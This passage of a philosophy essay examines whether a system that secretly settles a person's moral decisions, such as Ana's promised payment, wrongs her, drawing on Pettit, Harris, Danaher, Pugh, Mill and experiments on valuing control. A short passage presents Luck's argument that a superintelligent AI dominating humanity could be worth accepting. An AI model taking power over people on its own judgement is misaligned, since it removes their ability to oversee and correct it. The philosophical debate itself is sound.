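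In many countries, courts have a standby power to order an employer to deduct child maintenance from the wages of a parent who stops paying. The power covers even parents who always pay, but they can find out about it, challenge an order and vote for politicians who would change the law. Few people would say that it makes them unfree in the way the slave is. If Ana's system worked like this, she would have little to complain about under Pettit's theory. She would have a stronger complaint against a private firm that could secretly redirect her money, even if it never did.

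It also matters who holds the power. Sparrow writes both that the machine dominates its subjects and that the "enhancers" have power over the "enhanced". The second description fits Ana's system more accurately. A program that carries out instructions is a tool, and whoever can change the instructions dominates her. If the firm collapsed and nobody could access the system, it would still be an obstacle to her, but nobody would dominate her through it. A machine with its own aims might itself be a master, the possibility that worries Sparrow in 2023.

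Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. This test would miss any domination in Ana's case while the system is secret, because she would happily look her bank manager in the eye. The test relies on people usually having an accurate sense of where they stand, which Ana lacks.

### Two replies: Danaher and Luck

John Danaher (2016), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, is less worried about this kind of power. He is replying to Michael Hauskeller, who argues that morally enhanced people are unfree because others have gained control over how they feel and think. Danaher asks why we should object to other people's influence in particular, when genes, upbringing and accidents of personal history also shape how we behave. He adds that education depends on unequal power, which we accept because it helps children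 become the equals of the adults who teach them. Moral enhancement might do the same by making people better at recognising and responding to moral reasons. Hauskeller also objects to voluntary enhancement as a kind of self-enslavement, and Danaher answers that every important choice limits what our future selves can do.

The answer to the question about other people's influence is that only people, or something like them, can owe us anything, so only they can wrong us. Danaher's comparison with education is a stronger point. If a treatment improved Ana's judgement and then left nobody with power over her, she might well become less dependent on others. But parents and teachers normally lose their power as children grow up, whereas the firm behind a standby system keeps its power for as long as the system runs. So moral enhancement need not reduce political freedom, but the God Machine still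 might. The point about binding one's future self doesn't justify the system either, because Ana never agreed to it.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us but denies that this must be bad. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that could never act against our interests would let this happen, but one that dominated us could stop it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, under a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so. He also draws on Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

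Luck shows that domination can be worth accepting, but not that it is unobjectionable. His argument also depends on a dominator that would interfere only for the right reasons, and he is not confident that an AI would. Existing algorithms are further from that ideal. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that social media and advertising algorithms already threaten freedom in Pettit's sense, because they can influence people without their noticing and those people have little power over them. These algorithms are constantly at work, but the complaint about their lack of accountability would apply equally to a system that was waiting to act.

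### What Ana could complain about

Pettit's theory describes a condition Ana is in, but to show that someone wronged her, we also need a duty not to hold uncontrolled power over other people. The case of the kindly master makes such a duty plausible. His slave can demand to be freed, and the master can't justify refusing by saying that he has never interfered. He wrongs the slave by keeping him. If the firm behind Ana's system can redirect her money as it pleases, she can similarly demand that the firm give up that power or make its use open to challenge.

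Other accounts give her weaker grounds for complaint. If freedom means only that nobody actually prevents us from doing what we want, she has lost no freedom. On Locke's view she has lost an option, but she has a complaint only if someone took it from her and she was entitled to it. A consequentialist would ask whether the unused power makes anything worse, for instance by worrying her once she finds out or by tempting the firm to misuse it.

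Pettit's theory supports Ana's complaint that the firm can move her money without answering to her. She would have the same complaint even if she had never promised her brother anything. Her own judgement settled whether she would keep the promise, and she deserves the credit for paying.

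## Whether the freedom to do wrong is valuable in itself

In the Standby variant, Ana loses only the option of keeping money she had promised to her brother. Keeping it would have been wrong, so it is not obvious that she has lost anything worth having. John Harris would say that she has, because he thinks people who cannot do wrong are not free and cannot be good. His critics think the freedom to do wrong is worth very little, at least when the wrong is serious.

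### Milton's God and the freedom to fall

In Book III of *Paradise Lost*, God tells his Son that if Satan corrupts people, they will have only themselves to blame. He made them "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) takes the phrase "freedom to fall" from this line. As Harris reads it, God could have made people unable to fall, but even God could not have done so and left them free. Harris thinks we owe our sense of right and wrong to evolution, not to God, but he accepts the rest.

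Harris was arguing against Persson and Savulescu, and against Thomas Douglas, who had also defended biomedical moral enhancement. He preferred upbringing, education and anything else that helps people think better. These methods teach us what is good and leave us to decide whether to do it. If a treatment also determines whether we do it, he says, virtue disappears, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

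If Harris is right about virtue, the freedom to fall is valuable as a condition of virtue. That doesn't make it valuable in itself, and it would be worth little to someone who only ever used it to do harm. But he also makes the bolder claim that freedom is as precious as life, perhaps more so, and hopes he would have the courage to choose it over survival. People have often made that choice and we admire them for it, but they gave up their own lives, whereas a murderer who exercises his freedom to fall takes someone else's.

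Harris illustrates the joy of being free with a scene from William Golding's novel *Free Fall*. A small boy in a park realises that he can take any of the paths leading away from him, and dances down one of them. None of the paths leads to anything wicked, and he would presumably have been just as happy if the park keeper had fenced off a path that ended in a quarry. The scene shows that it is good to have a choice, but not that it is good to be able to do wrong.

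### Choosing wrongly and acting wrongly

Harris sometimes writes about the freedom to *do* immoral things and sometimes about the freedom to *choose* them. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, separates the two using Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent young man, undergoes an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he begins to form an intention to hurt someone, he feels so sick that he can't go through with it. The prison chaplain thinks Alex has lost the power to choose. Pugh disagrees, because Alex can still decide on violence but can no longer act on the decision. A revised technique that changed his emotions so that he never decided on violence would take away the choice itself.

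The same distinction separates two versions of the estate case. Blocking takes away Ana's power to act on her decision, and Alteration takes away the decision.

Pugh doesn't think Harris is merely careless, because the freedom to choose and the freedom to act are hard to separate. People can't intentionally do what they are unable to choose, and, as Aristotle observed, they make choices about what they believe to be in their power. Harris describes decision-making that can't lead to action as "both morally and practically barren".

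Pugh uses this remark to address a puzzle in Harris's writings. Harris says that virtue and moral responsibility require the freedom to fall, yet he also insists that he is not talking about praiseworthiness or the state of anybody's soul. Pugh suggests reading him as a kind of Aristotelian. For Aristotle, a good human life consists in virtuous *activity*, and having a virtuous disposition isn't enough. On Pugh's reading, Harris thinks that people are responsible in the way that matters only if their decisions affect what happens. Under the God Machine they don't, at least for grave wrongs, because the victim will be safe whatever anyone decides. Everybody therefore loses the chance of an active moral life, including people who would never consider killing.

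This makes Harris's position more attractive, since he is no longer defending a benefit that only murderers would use. But Pugh finds several weaknesses in it. Perhaps responsibility requires only that I control whether I am the author of an act, not whether the act happens one way or another. Perhaps it doesn't require alternatives at all, as Frankfurt argued. Aristotle also thought a good life needs friends, some wealth and some luck, all of which other people's crimes can take away, so preventing those crimes might protect more good lives than it spoils. And anyone who thinks well-being consists in pleasure, or in getting what one wants, will not accept that it depends on virtuous activity.

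Pugh therefore doubts that Harris has shown why the freedom to fall should outweigh moral conformity (doing what morality requires, for whatever reason). The God Machine strengthens this doubt because the murders it prevents are a very small part of ordinary moral life. People who live under it can still be generous or mean, brave or cowardly, and those choices still have effects.

### Little Alex

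Michael Hauskeller also uses Alex's story to defend the freedom to do wrong. He calls it the "Little Alex" problem. The chaplain suggests that a man who chooses to be bad may be in some way better than a man who has had goodness imposed on him. In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, Danaher reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. All things considered, it is morally better to be free to do bad things, and actually to do them, than to be forced to do good.
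2. Altering people's brains to improve their behaviour takes away their freedom to do bad things.
3. So altering people's brains is in some sense a morally inferior way of getting them to behave well.

Everyone can agree that the best world is one where people are free to do wrong but choose to do right, and that the worst is one where they are unfree and do wrong anyway. The first premise is that, among the worlds in between, one where free people sometimes do terrible things is better than one where nobody can do them. Hauskeller admits that he has no conclusive argument for this ranking, and that it depends on intuition and on how we weigh competing values.

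Alex's story is not a good test of those intuitions. The authorities make him ill with drugs and hold his eyes open while they force him to watch violent films. This would appall readers even if it had no effect on his freedom. Hauskeller notices that the story prompts two separate reactions: that it is wrong to force people to be good, and that the resulting goodness is somehow tainted. He regards the first as fairly uncontroversial. But someone could accept it and still think that a world where Alex can't hurt his victims is better for them and better overall.

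### Freedom as a multiplier

Danaher mainly objects that the first premise treats moral freedom as good in itself. In the 2018 version of *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, he proposes that it is more likely to be an "axiological catalyst", something with no value of its own that affects the value of other things, making good deeds better and bad deeds worse.

The idea fits many ordinary judgements. It is terrible if a man kills someone while sleepwalking, but worse if he does it awake and on purpose. Giving to charity is better when nobody has pressured you into it. Danaher's earlier version of the paper, from 2016, took a slightly different view of bad deeds. It followed Derk Pereboom and Steve Maitzen, who argue that when we judge a man who has savagely murdered ten people, we give no weight at all to the fact that he did it freely, not even as a small point in his favour that the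 deaths outweigh. On either view, the man's freedom doesn't make the murders any better.

On Danaher's view, nothing valuable is lost when a passer-by stops a murder. The would-be murderer's freedom would have been valuable only if he had used it well, and committing the murder freely would have made it worse.

If freedom only makes bad decisions worse, it also seems better to change Ana's mind in advance than to let her decide and then stop her. In Blocking she freely decides to cheat her brother, which is presumably bad even if the decision has no effect, whereas in Alteration she never makes that decision. Yet most people would feel that tampering with her mind is the more serious intrusion. They may be right, but the value of being free to do wrong can't be the reason.

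On the multiplier view, a good deed that someone is forced to do keeps some of its value. Ana's brother gets his money, but the payment lacks the extra value it would have had if she had freely chosen to make it. If she would otherwise have kept the money, the system has replaced a freely chosen wrong with a forced good deed, so no free good deed is lost. If she would have paid anyway, as she might have in Pre-emption, the system has made her payment less valuable. The loss therefore falls only on people who would have done the right thing.

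A defender of Harris could object to Pereboom and Maitzen that the freedom to do wrong might be valuable even though each wrong act is worth nothing. Freedom of speech, for example, is valuable even though a hateful speech is no better for being freely made. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't fully support Harris's position. We protect hateful speech largely because we don't trust anyone to decide which speeches to ban, and because a general freedom to speak has so many good uses. These reasons justify protecting broad freedoms that include some bad options, but they don't show that the bad options are valuable in themselves, and they give little support to a freedom as narrow as the freedom to commit murder.

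### The problem of evil

Philosophers of religion have argued about the same question for much longer. If God is all-powerful, all-knowing and good, it is hard to see why he lets people do evil. According to the free will defence, evil results from our freedom to do it, and this freedom is so valuable that a good God would give it to us anyway. Anyone who accepts this must, like Harris, rank a free world with some evil above an unfree world with none.

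In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan finds that ranking intolerable. He tells his brother about a couple who systematically abused their little daughter. People have told him such things must be allowed because human beings could not otherwise have known good and evil. Ivan asks why anyone should know them "when it costs so much". Persson and Savulescu quote this passage against Harris, who had called their machine "a million times worse than Milton's God".

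Persson and Savulescu compare the God Machine, which would always block a decision to torture a child, with an all-powerful God, who could block it but never does. They think this counts in the machine's favour, and are puzzled that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of such a God but not with the machine. They write that any good there might be in the freedom to commit an atrocity is "vanishingly small" beside the harm to the victims. They could have added that the victims lose freedom too. The parents in Ivan's story exercise their freedom by destroying their daughter's, so even someone who cared only about freedom would have a reason to stop them.

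A believer has some replies that Harris can't use. God might make it up to the child in another life, or have reasons that humans can't understand. And if the free will defence aims only to prove that God and evil could both exist, it need only show that freedom might be worth the evil it allows. Harris has to show that freedom is in fact worth it, in this world and with no afterlife to compensate anybody.

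### Would Harris stop an attacker?

Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, adapts a standard reply to the free will defence. If I see one person about to murder another, I should step in, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to do evil. The obvious explanation is that the evil outweighs the value of his freedom. Douglas concludes that improving people's motives could also be worth some loss of freedom.

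Harris would surely step in too. His article praises Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. Schuringa probably saved everyone on board, and Harris doesn't suggest he should have hesitated out of respect for the bomber's freedom.

Harris might say that Schuringa interfered only with what the bomber did, since the man had already made his choice. It is consistent to tackle bombers and to oppose machines that change people's decisions. According to Pugh, Christoph Bublitz takes roughly this position. He thinks that harm can easily outweigh the freedom to carry out evil acts, but that interfering with the freedom to choose would be deeply problematic. However, someone who says this has given up the claim that people must be able to succeed in doing wrong. They should have no objection to a world in which everyone can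 decide to commit murder and every attempt fails. Harris can't be content with that world, because he thinks decisions without effects are barren.

He could say instead that a rescuer like Schuringa prevents one crime and leaves crime in general possible, whereas the God Machine prevents them all. But then it would be bad for rescuers to become too good at their job. If a police force got steadily better at preventing murders until one year there were none, this view implies that the last improvement deprived everyone of something valuable, and that the city had a reason to allow an occasional murder. It is hard to believe that anyone would accept this about their own city. People might well worry about how the police achieved this, for instance if they listened to every conversation, but that is a worry about surveillance and power.

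A rescuer can consistently stop an attacker and hold that the attacker's freedom has *some* value. The rescuer can also consistently think that minds deserve a protection that actions don't. But the rescuer can't easily maintain that the attacker's freedom to carry out the attack is valuable enough to justify letting it happen.

### People who could never bring themselves to do it

Some people could not bring themselves to cheat a brother, let alone kill anyone, and we don't usually think this makes them less free. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2011 that serious wrongdoing is psychologically impossible for people of good character, but that these people are not necessarily less free than those who sometimes give in to temptation. On this view, a treatment that gave more people such a character would not make them less free either.

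In *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, Diéguez and Véliz develop the argument with an example. Jane has a dollar to spend in a shop that sells ninety-nine things, and she buys chocolate. If the shop had also stocked rat poison, which she has no use for, she would have bought the same chocolate and been no freer. They add that better motives can reveal options as well as remove them. A woman whose rival is making her life impossible may be able to think only of leaving town or killing the rival. With less hatred and fear, she might become incapable of murder but notice that she could try persuasion or make amends.

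Douglas similarly argues that some interventions make people freer. He imagines a judge, James, who grew up in a racist environment and knows that his emotional reactions still bias him against African-American defendants. A drug that weakens these reactions would make it easier for James to act on his considered judgement. Douglas contrasts this with implanting a powerful desire to give to charity, which might well restrict a person's freedom. He concludes only that changing emotions directly is sometimes impermissible, and the contrast between the two cases supports that claim.

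These arguments work less well for the people whom a God Machine would stop. Jane has no use for the rat poison, but Alex wants to commit violence. Being unwilling to do something is also different from being unable to do it. An honest woman could keep her brother's money but doesn't want to, whereas Ana, in Standby, could not keep it even if she wanted to. Harris can therefore agree that people of good character are free and still deny that it follows that people whose options somebody has closed are free too.

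By 2014 Harris had changed his emphasis. In passages that Diéguez and Véliz quote, he accepts that some forms of moral enhancement would leave room for freedom, but objects that many of them change attitudes directly, without going through reasoning, so that "morality is bypassed". He redefines the freedom to fall as the freedom to decide, for reasons, whether to fall. This is a better objection, and it no longer depends on wicked options having any value. Someone who can't bring herself to cheat because she sees what is wrong with it has exercised the freedom Harris now describes. Ana, in the Alteration variant, has not exercised it, although she too pays and wants to pay.

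Diéguez and Véliz reply with an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the brain reduced racial bias in sixty Dutch students. Nobody gave the students any arguments, yet the stimulation apparently left them better able to control reactions they didn't want. If that is right, bypassing someone's reasoning at one moment can help them reason later. That would count in favour of treatments like James's drug, but not of a system that settles a particular decision and leaves the person's reasoning unchanged.

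### Something worth having and something one is owed

Most of this debate is about whether the freedom to do wrong is valuable. Answering that question does not settle whether taking the freedom away wrongs the person who had it, or vice versa.

People can lose valuable things without anyone wronging them, as when a computer fault cancels a passport. If the freedom to fall were as valuable as Harris thinks, we would all have a reason to preserve it, as we have a reason to preserve a beautiful coastline. But we would need a further argument to show that we owed it to Ana in particular to do so.

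Taking something worthless from someone can also wrong them. If a guest throws away a vase you never liked, you may be glad it is gone, but it was yours and he should have asked. Similarly, Ana might agree that being able to cheat her brother was never worth anything to her, and still object that the decision was hers and somebody else took it. The multiplier view does not answer this objection, because it concerns what makes deeds better or worse, not who is entitled to decide. Hauskeller's complaint about other people's control, which Pugh treats as separate from Harris's objection, is closer to Ana's.

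Persson and Savulescu claim that the freedom to commit atrocities has little value and that no one has a right to it. Comparing this freedom with the victims' suffering supports only the first claim, because a right can protect a choice that has very little value. They therefore need a separate argument that a would-be murderer has no right to choose murder, and a different one for Ana, who was only going to break a promise.

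## How consequentialists count the loss of a decision

If somebody else took a decision that was Ana's to make, most people would think she had at least some grounds for complaint. Consequentialists can explain why anyone should have left the decision to her only if they find something bad in the outcome, or in the outcomes such acts usually have. Some look only at results such as welfare, and find nothing bad. Others count choosing as part of the outcome. Still others defend rules against bypassing because they expect a society with such rules to do better in the long run.

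### Counting only welfare

Suppose that in Pre-emption Ana was going to pay anyway. Her brother has his half, she has hers, and the system has spared her a few nights of worry. A consequentialist who counts only welfare will conclude that she has no complaint, because the system's designers owed her at most a fair weighing of her welfare against everyone else's, and she got one.

For consequentialists, the method matters only through its effects. Specker and colleagues report a related argument from Mark Walker, who proposed using genetics to promote virtue. Walker argues that if it is wrong to promote virtue in order to make people morally better, then much education and socialisation is mistaken too. This argument works against people who object to the aim, but those who object to the method can reply that a teacher, unlike a gene, gives pupils something to think about.

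Ana may be furious when she finds out, and her fury counts as a harm. But the designers could have prevented it by hiding the transfer better. If welfare is all that matters, that would have been as good as asking her first, though most people would say the extra concealment made things worse.

If welfare consists in pleasure, a bypass that Ana never notices does not make her worse off. If it consists in getting what one wants, and she wanted to settle the matter herself, the system has made her worse off in that respect, even if she never finds out. So some consequentialists who count only welfare can recognize a loss, but only for people who want to decide.

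### Choosing as part of the outcome

John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian, but he didn't think a person could live well if others always kept him from making mistakes. In *On Liberty*, he admits that someone who never chose for himself might be "guided in some good path" and kept out of harm's way, and then asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

Part of his answer is that people exercise their judgement, and even their moral preference, only when they choose, and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. Somebody who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. If this were his whole answer, choosing would be valuable in the way that exercise is, and Ana would lose about as much from a single bypass as from one missed session at the gym.

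But Mill thinks it matters not only what people do but also "what manner of men they are". He imagines "automatons in human form" that build houses, fight battles, try lawsuits and even say prayers, and he says it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them, even the starved specimens of humanity he saw around him. The loss can't lie in the work, since the automatons do it. However, Mill is writing about replacing people, not about relieving them of a task. When the system pays Ana's brother, it doesn't replace her, and she still has plenty of other decisions to make. The passage gives us a reason to think that a life without choices would be a poor one however smoothly it went, but not a reason to object to every bypass.

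Ana's decision also affects her brother, so it falls under Mill's exception for preventing harm to others. Mill thinks that when society stops someone from injuring others, the person loses some chance to develop, but mostly a chance he would have taken by doing so. He also benefits, because being held to strict rules of justice develops his concern for the good of others. This is a fair defence of Blocking, where Ana is held to a rule and may learn from it. It works less well for Pre-emption. If the money leaves her account before she has made up her mind, nobody has held her to a rule, and she has little to learn from.

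In a 1997 article, Amartya Sen offered a more general way to include choice in the description of an outcome. Gray explains in *Optimization and Maximization* that a "culmination" description covers only what someone chose, narrowly defined, such as the goods they end up with. Sen contrasts this with a "comprehensive" description, which also covers how the outcome came about, including who did the choosing. His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but who would not rush to take it himself. The chair is equally comfortable either way, but he doesn't want to be the person who grabbed it.

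In the same way, the brother's money can be part of two different outcomes, one in which Ana kept her promise and one in which a machine paid on her behalf. A consequentialist can rank the first higher and still hold that only outcomes matter.

If an outcome can include how it came about, it can also include the fact that somebody broke a promise or violated a right, and then almost any moral view can be presented as a view about outcomes. A consequentialist who wants to keep a distinct position has to say that we can add up these losses and trade them against each other.

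That also limits what Ana can complain about. If the designers gave proper weight to her choosing for herself and found that her brother's need was greater, they did what a consequentialist thinks they should have done. She has lost something, but they gave her everything they owed her.

### What a lost decision would have to be worth

If people can trade choice against other goods, we need to know how much choice is worth. David DeGrazia warned against exaggerating the value of freedom, but he still thinks it has some. An invented example helps show when other goods would make up for losing freedom.

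Suppose people left alone would get 80 of 100 moral decisions right, a system would get 95 right, and each wrong decision does 10 units of harm. People's mistakes would then cause 200 units of harm and the system's would cause 50, so using the system prevents 150. If it takes over all 100 decisions, that benefit disappears once each bypass counts as 1.5 units of harm. Anyone who thinks losing a moral decision is at least a sixth as bad as getting one wrong should reject this system.

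Now suppose the system acts only in the 20 cases that would go wrong, and puts 15 of them right. It still saves 150 units, but with only 20 bypasses, so the break-even point rises to 7.5 units per bypass. A selective system can therefore be worth having even if losing a decision is nearly three-quarters as bad as making the wrong one. The God Machine is selective in this way, and a murder is far worse than a typical bad decision, so the machine's defenders can admit that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and still defend it.

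The two systems' mistakes can also affect different people. Some of the first system's five mistakes may be in decisions that people would have got right, and those people have an ordinary complaint about harm. The selective system's five mistakes all affect people who would have decided wrongly anyway.

But the figure of 7.5 depends on the system predicting exactly which 20 decisions will go wrong. Suppose instead that its predictions are imperfect, and it steps in 40 times and catches 16 of the 20 bad decisions. It corrects 12 of those but spoils 2 of the 24 decisions that would have gone well. This leaves ten fewer wrong decisions and saves 100 units, so stepping in breaks even if each lost decision counts as a loss of 2.5 units. Moderately bad prediction removes most of the advantage of being selective.

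The calculation also assumes that people the system leaves alone lose nothing. If everyone loses half a unit by living under it, because it watches them or because its owners might misuse it, the total loss is 50 units before the system intervenes at all. Even with perfect prediction, the break-even loss then falls from 7.5 to 5.

Finally, every bypass in the example is treated as an equal loss. On Danaher's view of freedom as a multiplier, there would be a loss only in bypassing the 24 people in the guessing case who were about to decide well.

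### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control over a decision apart from what they hope to gain by it. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published an influential experiment in 2014, which Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux repeated in France and Japan for *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020). One player, the principal, can keep the right to run a risky project or hand it to another player, the agent. Whoever has the right picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs money. The principal states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the right. At that effort level, keeping the right and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

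In the second part, the principal sees a series of lotteries and names the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each one. She doesn't know that the experimenters built the lotteries from her earlier answers. Suppose she chose an effort of 50 for herself and demanded at least 40 from the agent. One lottery gives her what she would have faced by keeping the decision, an even chance of 195 points or 75. Another gives her what she would have faced by handing it over at her minimum, a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and otherwise 100. If she prices the first at 140 and the second at 160, keeping the decision must have been worth 20 points to her, because she had earlier treated the two options as equal.

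In the original Swiss data, the average gap was 27 points. Among 274 principals in France and Japan, it ranged from 19 to 42 points, or 13 to 25 per cent, depending on the country and the version of the experiment. The sums were small, since 100 points were worth €2.50 in France, but the pattern was consistent, and on average 89 per cent of the principals valued the lotteries that represented delegating more highly.

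Ferreira and colleagues also tested the reasons for this premium. In one version they replaced the agent with a computer program, so that the principal had nobody to escape from and nobody to control. A premium remained, at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. They concluded that the only significant motive was self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. They had expected people to care about independence from others as well, and an earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, had found that people do. The disagreement matters for Ana because people who mainly dislike interference by others may mind being bypassed by a machine less than by a meddling cousin, at least until they consider who programmed it. If people mainly want to carry out their own decisions, it makes little difference which of the two bypasses them.

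In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was to get it right. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. The participants did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. Overconfidence can't explain this, because the calculation already uses the participants' own estimates, however inflated.

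In *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (2023), Freundt, Herz and Kopp report the experiment closest to a bypass with an equally good result. They gave each participant ten choices between lotteries, adjusting the prizes until they found two lotteries that the person valued equally. Then they asked how much the person would pay to choose between those two instead of having somebody else choose. Anyone interested only in the result should have paid nothing. The 1,395 online participants were willing to pay an average premium of 4 to 5 per cent of the value of the decision. Participants who chose consistently could have gained less than 1 per cent by picking the better lottery themselves, so small errors in matching the lotteries don't explain the premium.

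Preferences in that sample varied a good deal around the average: 54.4 per cent would pay to choose, 18.8 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 26.5 per cent would pay *not* to choose. Freundt, Herz and Kopp call this last group a substantial minority in *Choosing (not) to choose*, the published version of the study. A consequentialist who counts preferences would have to say that bypassing these people benefits them slightly.

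If a 5 per cent premium applied to a moral decision with 10 units at stake, losing the decision would count as a loss of half a unit, well below the 1.5 at which even the indiscriminate system stops being worthwhile. But the premium may well not carry over, because the participants were choosing between gambles, which have little to do with who they are, while Ana is deciding whether to keep her word to her brother. She may care far more about making that decision herself, or she may be one of the people who would give something up to avoid making it.

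Even a strong preference for control would not prove that taking control away wrongs anyone. People will pay for many things that nobody owes them, such as a window seat or power over others. Freundt and colleagues cite an experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman in which participants gave up money to determine what other people received, and nobody thinks we wrong such people by refusing them that power. The absence of a preference for control doesn't prove that there is no wrong, either. Someone who would pay to avoid a decision can ask another person to make it, but that doesn't mean a stranger may make it without asking. Consequentialists can use the experiments to count the loss of a decision, but not to establish who was entitled to make it.

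### Rules for systems that make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the system is as good as its designers say. Rule consequentialists rely less on this assumption. They judge an act by the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. They can therefore condemn a bypass that did no harm if a rule permitting such bypasses would do harm overall.

One reason is that the people who interfere are often wrong. Mill argues that people should be allowed to try different ways of living because humans are fallible, and in the next chapter he adds that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. The literature on moral enhancement describes many possible mistakes. Specker and colleagues quote the worry that strengthening empathy unevenly would make people more willing to let strangers suffer to spare those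 close to them. If a system strengthened Ana's feelings for her brother, he might get his money at the expense of someone to whom she owed more.

Another reason is that good intentions do not prevent abuse. Robert Sprinkle, discussing Walker's genetic proposal, points out that the eugenics movement considered itself progressive too. The people who ran it presumably calculated that it would do more good than harm.

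Bypassing may also make people worse at deciding, as Mill feared. Specker and colleagues report John Shook's concern that moral enhancers could reduce people's opportunity and capacity for serious ethical thinking. He imagines a future in which anyone who thinks too hard about a dilemma is told that their enhancer needs adjusting. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) similarly examines how AI systems that help people make decisions at work affect their ability to make informed judgements and form their own values in their field.

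The break-even calculation can hide this kind of damage. Suppose that after some years under the system people are so out of practice that they would get only 70 decisions right. The system now saves 250 units instead of 150, and the break-even loss per bypass rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The system looks more valuable because it has made people worse at deciding. The calculation should instead compare the system's results with how well people would have decided if it had never been introduced.

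A rule consequentialist might therefore support a rule against banks paying their customers' moral debts without asking them. Ana would then have a complaint even if the payment did no damage, because the bank broke a rule that exists to protect its customers. But her complaint would be rather indirect, since she would be objecting that systems like this often go wrong, when hers did not. J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for sticking to a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good.

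The usual answer is that such cases are seldom clear, and that a rule with an exception for people who feel certain would restrain hardly anyone. That is a good reason for a bank to keep the rule, but it explains less well what was wrong with this particular payment. The answer also depends on the facts. If a system had a long public record of getting things right and customers could easily challenge it, the best rules might allow it to make such payments, just as they allow courts to take child maintenance from a parent's wages.

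### One bypass to prevent five

A consequentialist who values choice and a deontologist may both think the system should have left Ana alone. They differ on whether someone may bypass her to protect other people's decisions.

Suppose an engineer learns that a colleague is about to make the system settle five other customers' decisions without asking them. Each has promised money to a relative, as Ana has, and all six would have paid. The engineer can lock the colleague out only by running a procedure that settles Ana's decision for her. Whatever the engineer does, the relatives will get their money and nobody will ever find out, but the choice determines whether one person loses a decision or five do.

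If lost decisions are bad, and five are worse than one, the engineer should bypass Ana. Most deontologists would say the engineer must not. Critics such as Samuel Scheffler find this kind of refusal paradoxical. If bypassing people is so objectionable, it is odd to object to an act that would reduce it. The deontologist can't say that Ana's decision matters more than the others, because it doesn't.

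The standard reply is that the engineer has a duty to Ana not to take Ana's decision, and a similar duty to each of the other five, but no duty to keep the number of bypasses down. If she refuses to take Ana's decision, she breaks none of these duties. Robert Nozick made the point by distinguishing rights that we treat as goals from rights that limit how we may pursue our goals. Promises work in much the same way. Few people find it paradoxical that a woman who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch shouldn't stand him up so that five strangers will keep their own lunch appointments.

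The comparison helps, but the friend has a special claim on the woman because she made him a promise. The engineer has made no promise to Ana, so we still need to know why she should give Ana's claim more weight than the claims of five people she could protect. Frances Kamm answers that if the engineer may take Ana's decision whenever that protects enough others, then nobody's decisions are fully their own, including those of the five. Critics reply that decisions are not very secure either if nobody may protect them.

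Sen's comprehensive outcomes make the test less clear-cut. Gray presents Sen's distinction alongside Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself. If he refuses, the executioner kills them all. On a narrow description, refusing leads to nineteen more deaths, but a comprehensive description also includes the fact that Jim has killed someone if he shoots. If Jim may give that fact extra weight because the killing would be *his*, he can refuse and still claim to be choosing the best outcome, and so can the engineer. But then the best outcome from her standpoint differs from the best outcome from a bystander's. Many consequentialists would reject that because they think everyone should try to bring about the same results.

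A rule consequentialist could also tell the engineer to refuse, since people would easily abuse a rule that let them bypass one customer whenever they thought it would protect five. Unlike the deontologist, though, the rule consequentialist would change their mind if they were sure that nobody would abuse the rule.

It is easier to refuse to sacrifice one person for others when she would die than when she would only lose a decision she was going to make the same way. Many deontologists would let the engineer bypass Ana to stop a colleague from bypassing five thousand people, but would say she owed Ana an explanation and an apology afterwards. A consequentialist who thinks the engineer weighed the outcomes correctly can agree that apologising would be kind, but will find it harder to say what she has to apologise for.

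## Deontological accounts of a wrong without harm

A deontologist can say what the engineer would have to apologise for, which is breaching a duty to Ana. The general argument runs as follows:

1. It is possible to wrong someone without making them worse off.
2. Some decisions are a person's own to make.
3. Anyone who settles such a decision without that person breaches a duty owed to them.
4. So anyone who does this wrongs the person, even if the result is good.

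This conclusion doesn't settle whether the engineer should have bypassed Ana anyway. Suppose a doctor, with the best of motives, secretly injects you with an effective vaccine that has no side effects. In *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, Douglas (2025) says that the doctor infringes your right against interference with your body, but may have enough justification for doing so. An infringement counts as a violation only if it lacks enough justification. An engineer who bypasses Ana to protect five thousand other customers may likewise infringe her right without violating it.

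### The stranger who takes a nap

A stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, takes a nap in your bed and leaves. He damages nothing, you never find out, and his visit has no other effects. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks the stranger has still wronged you.

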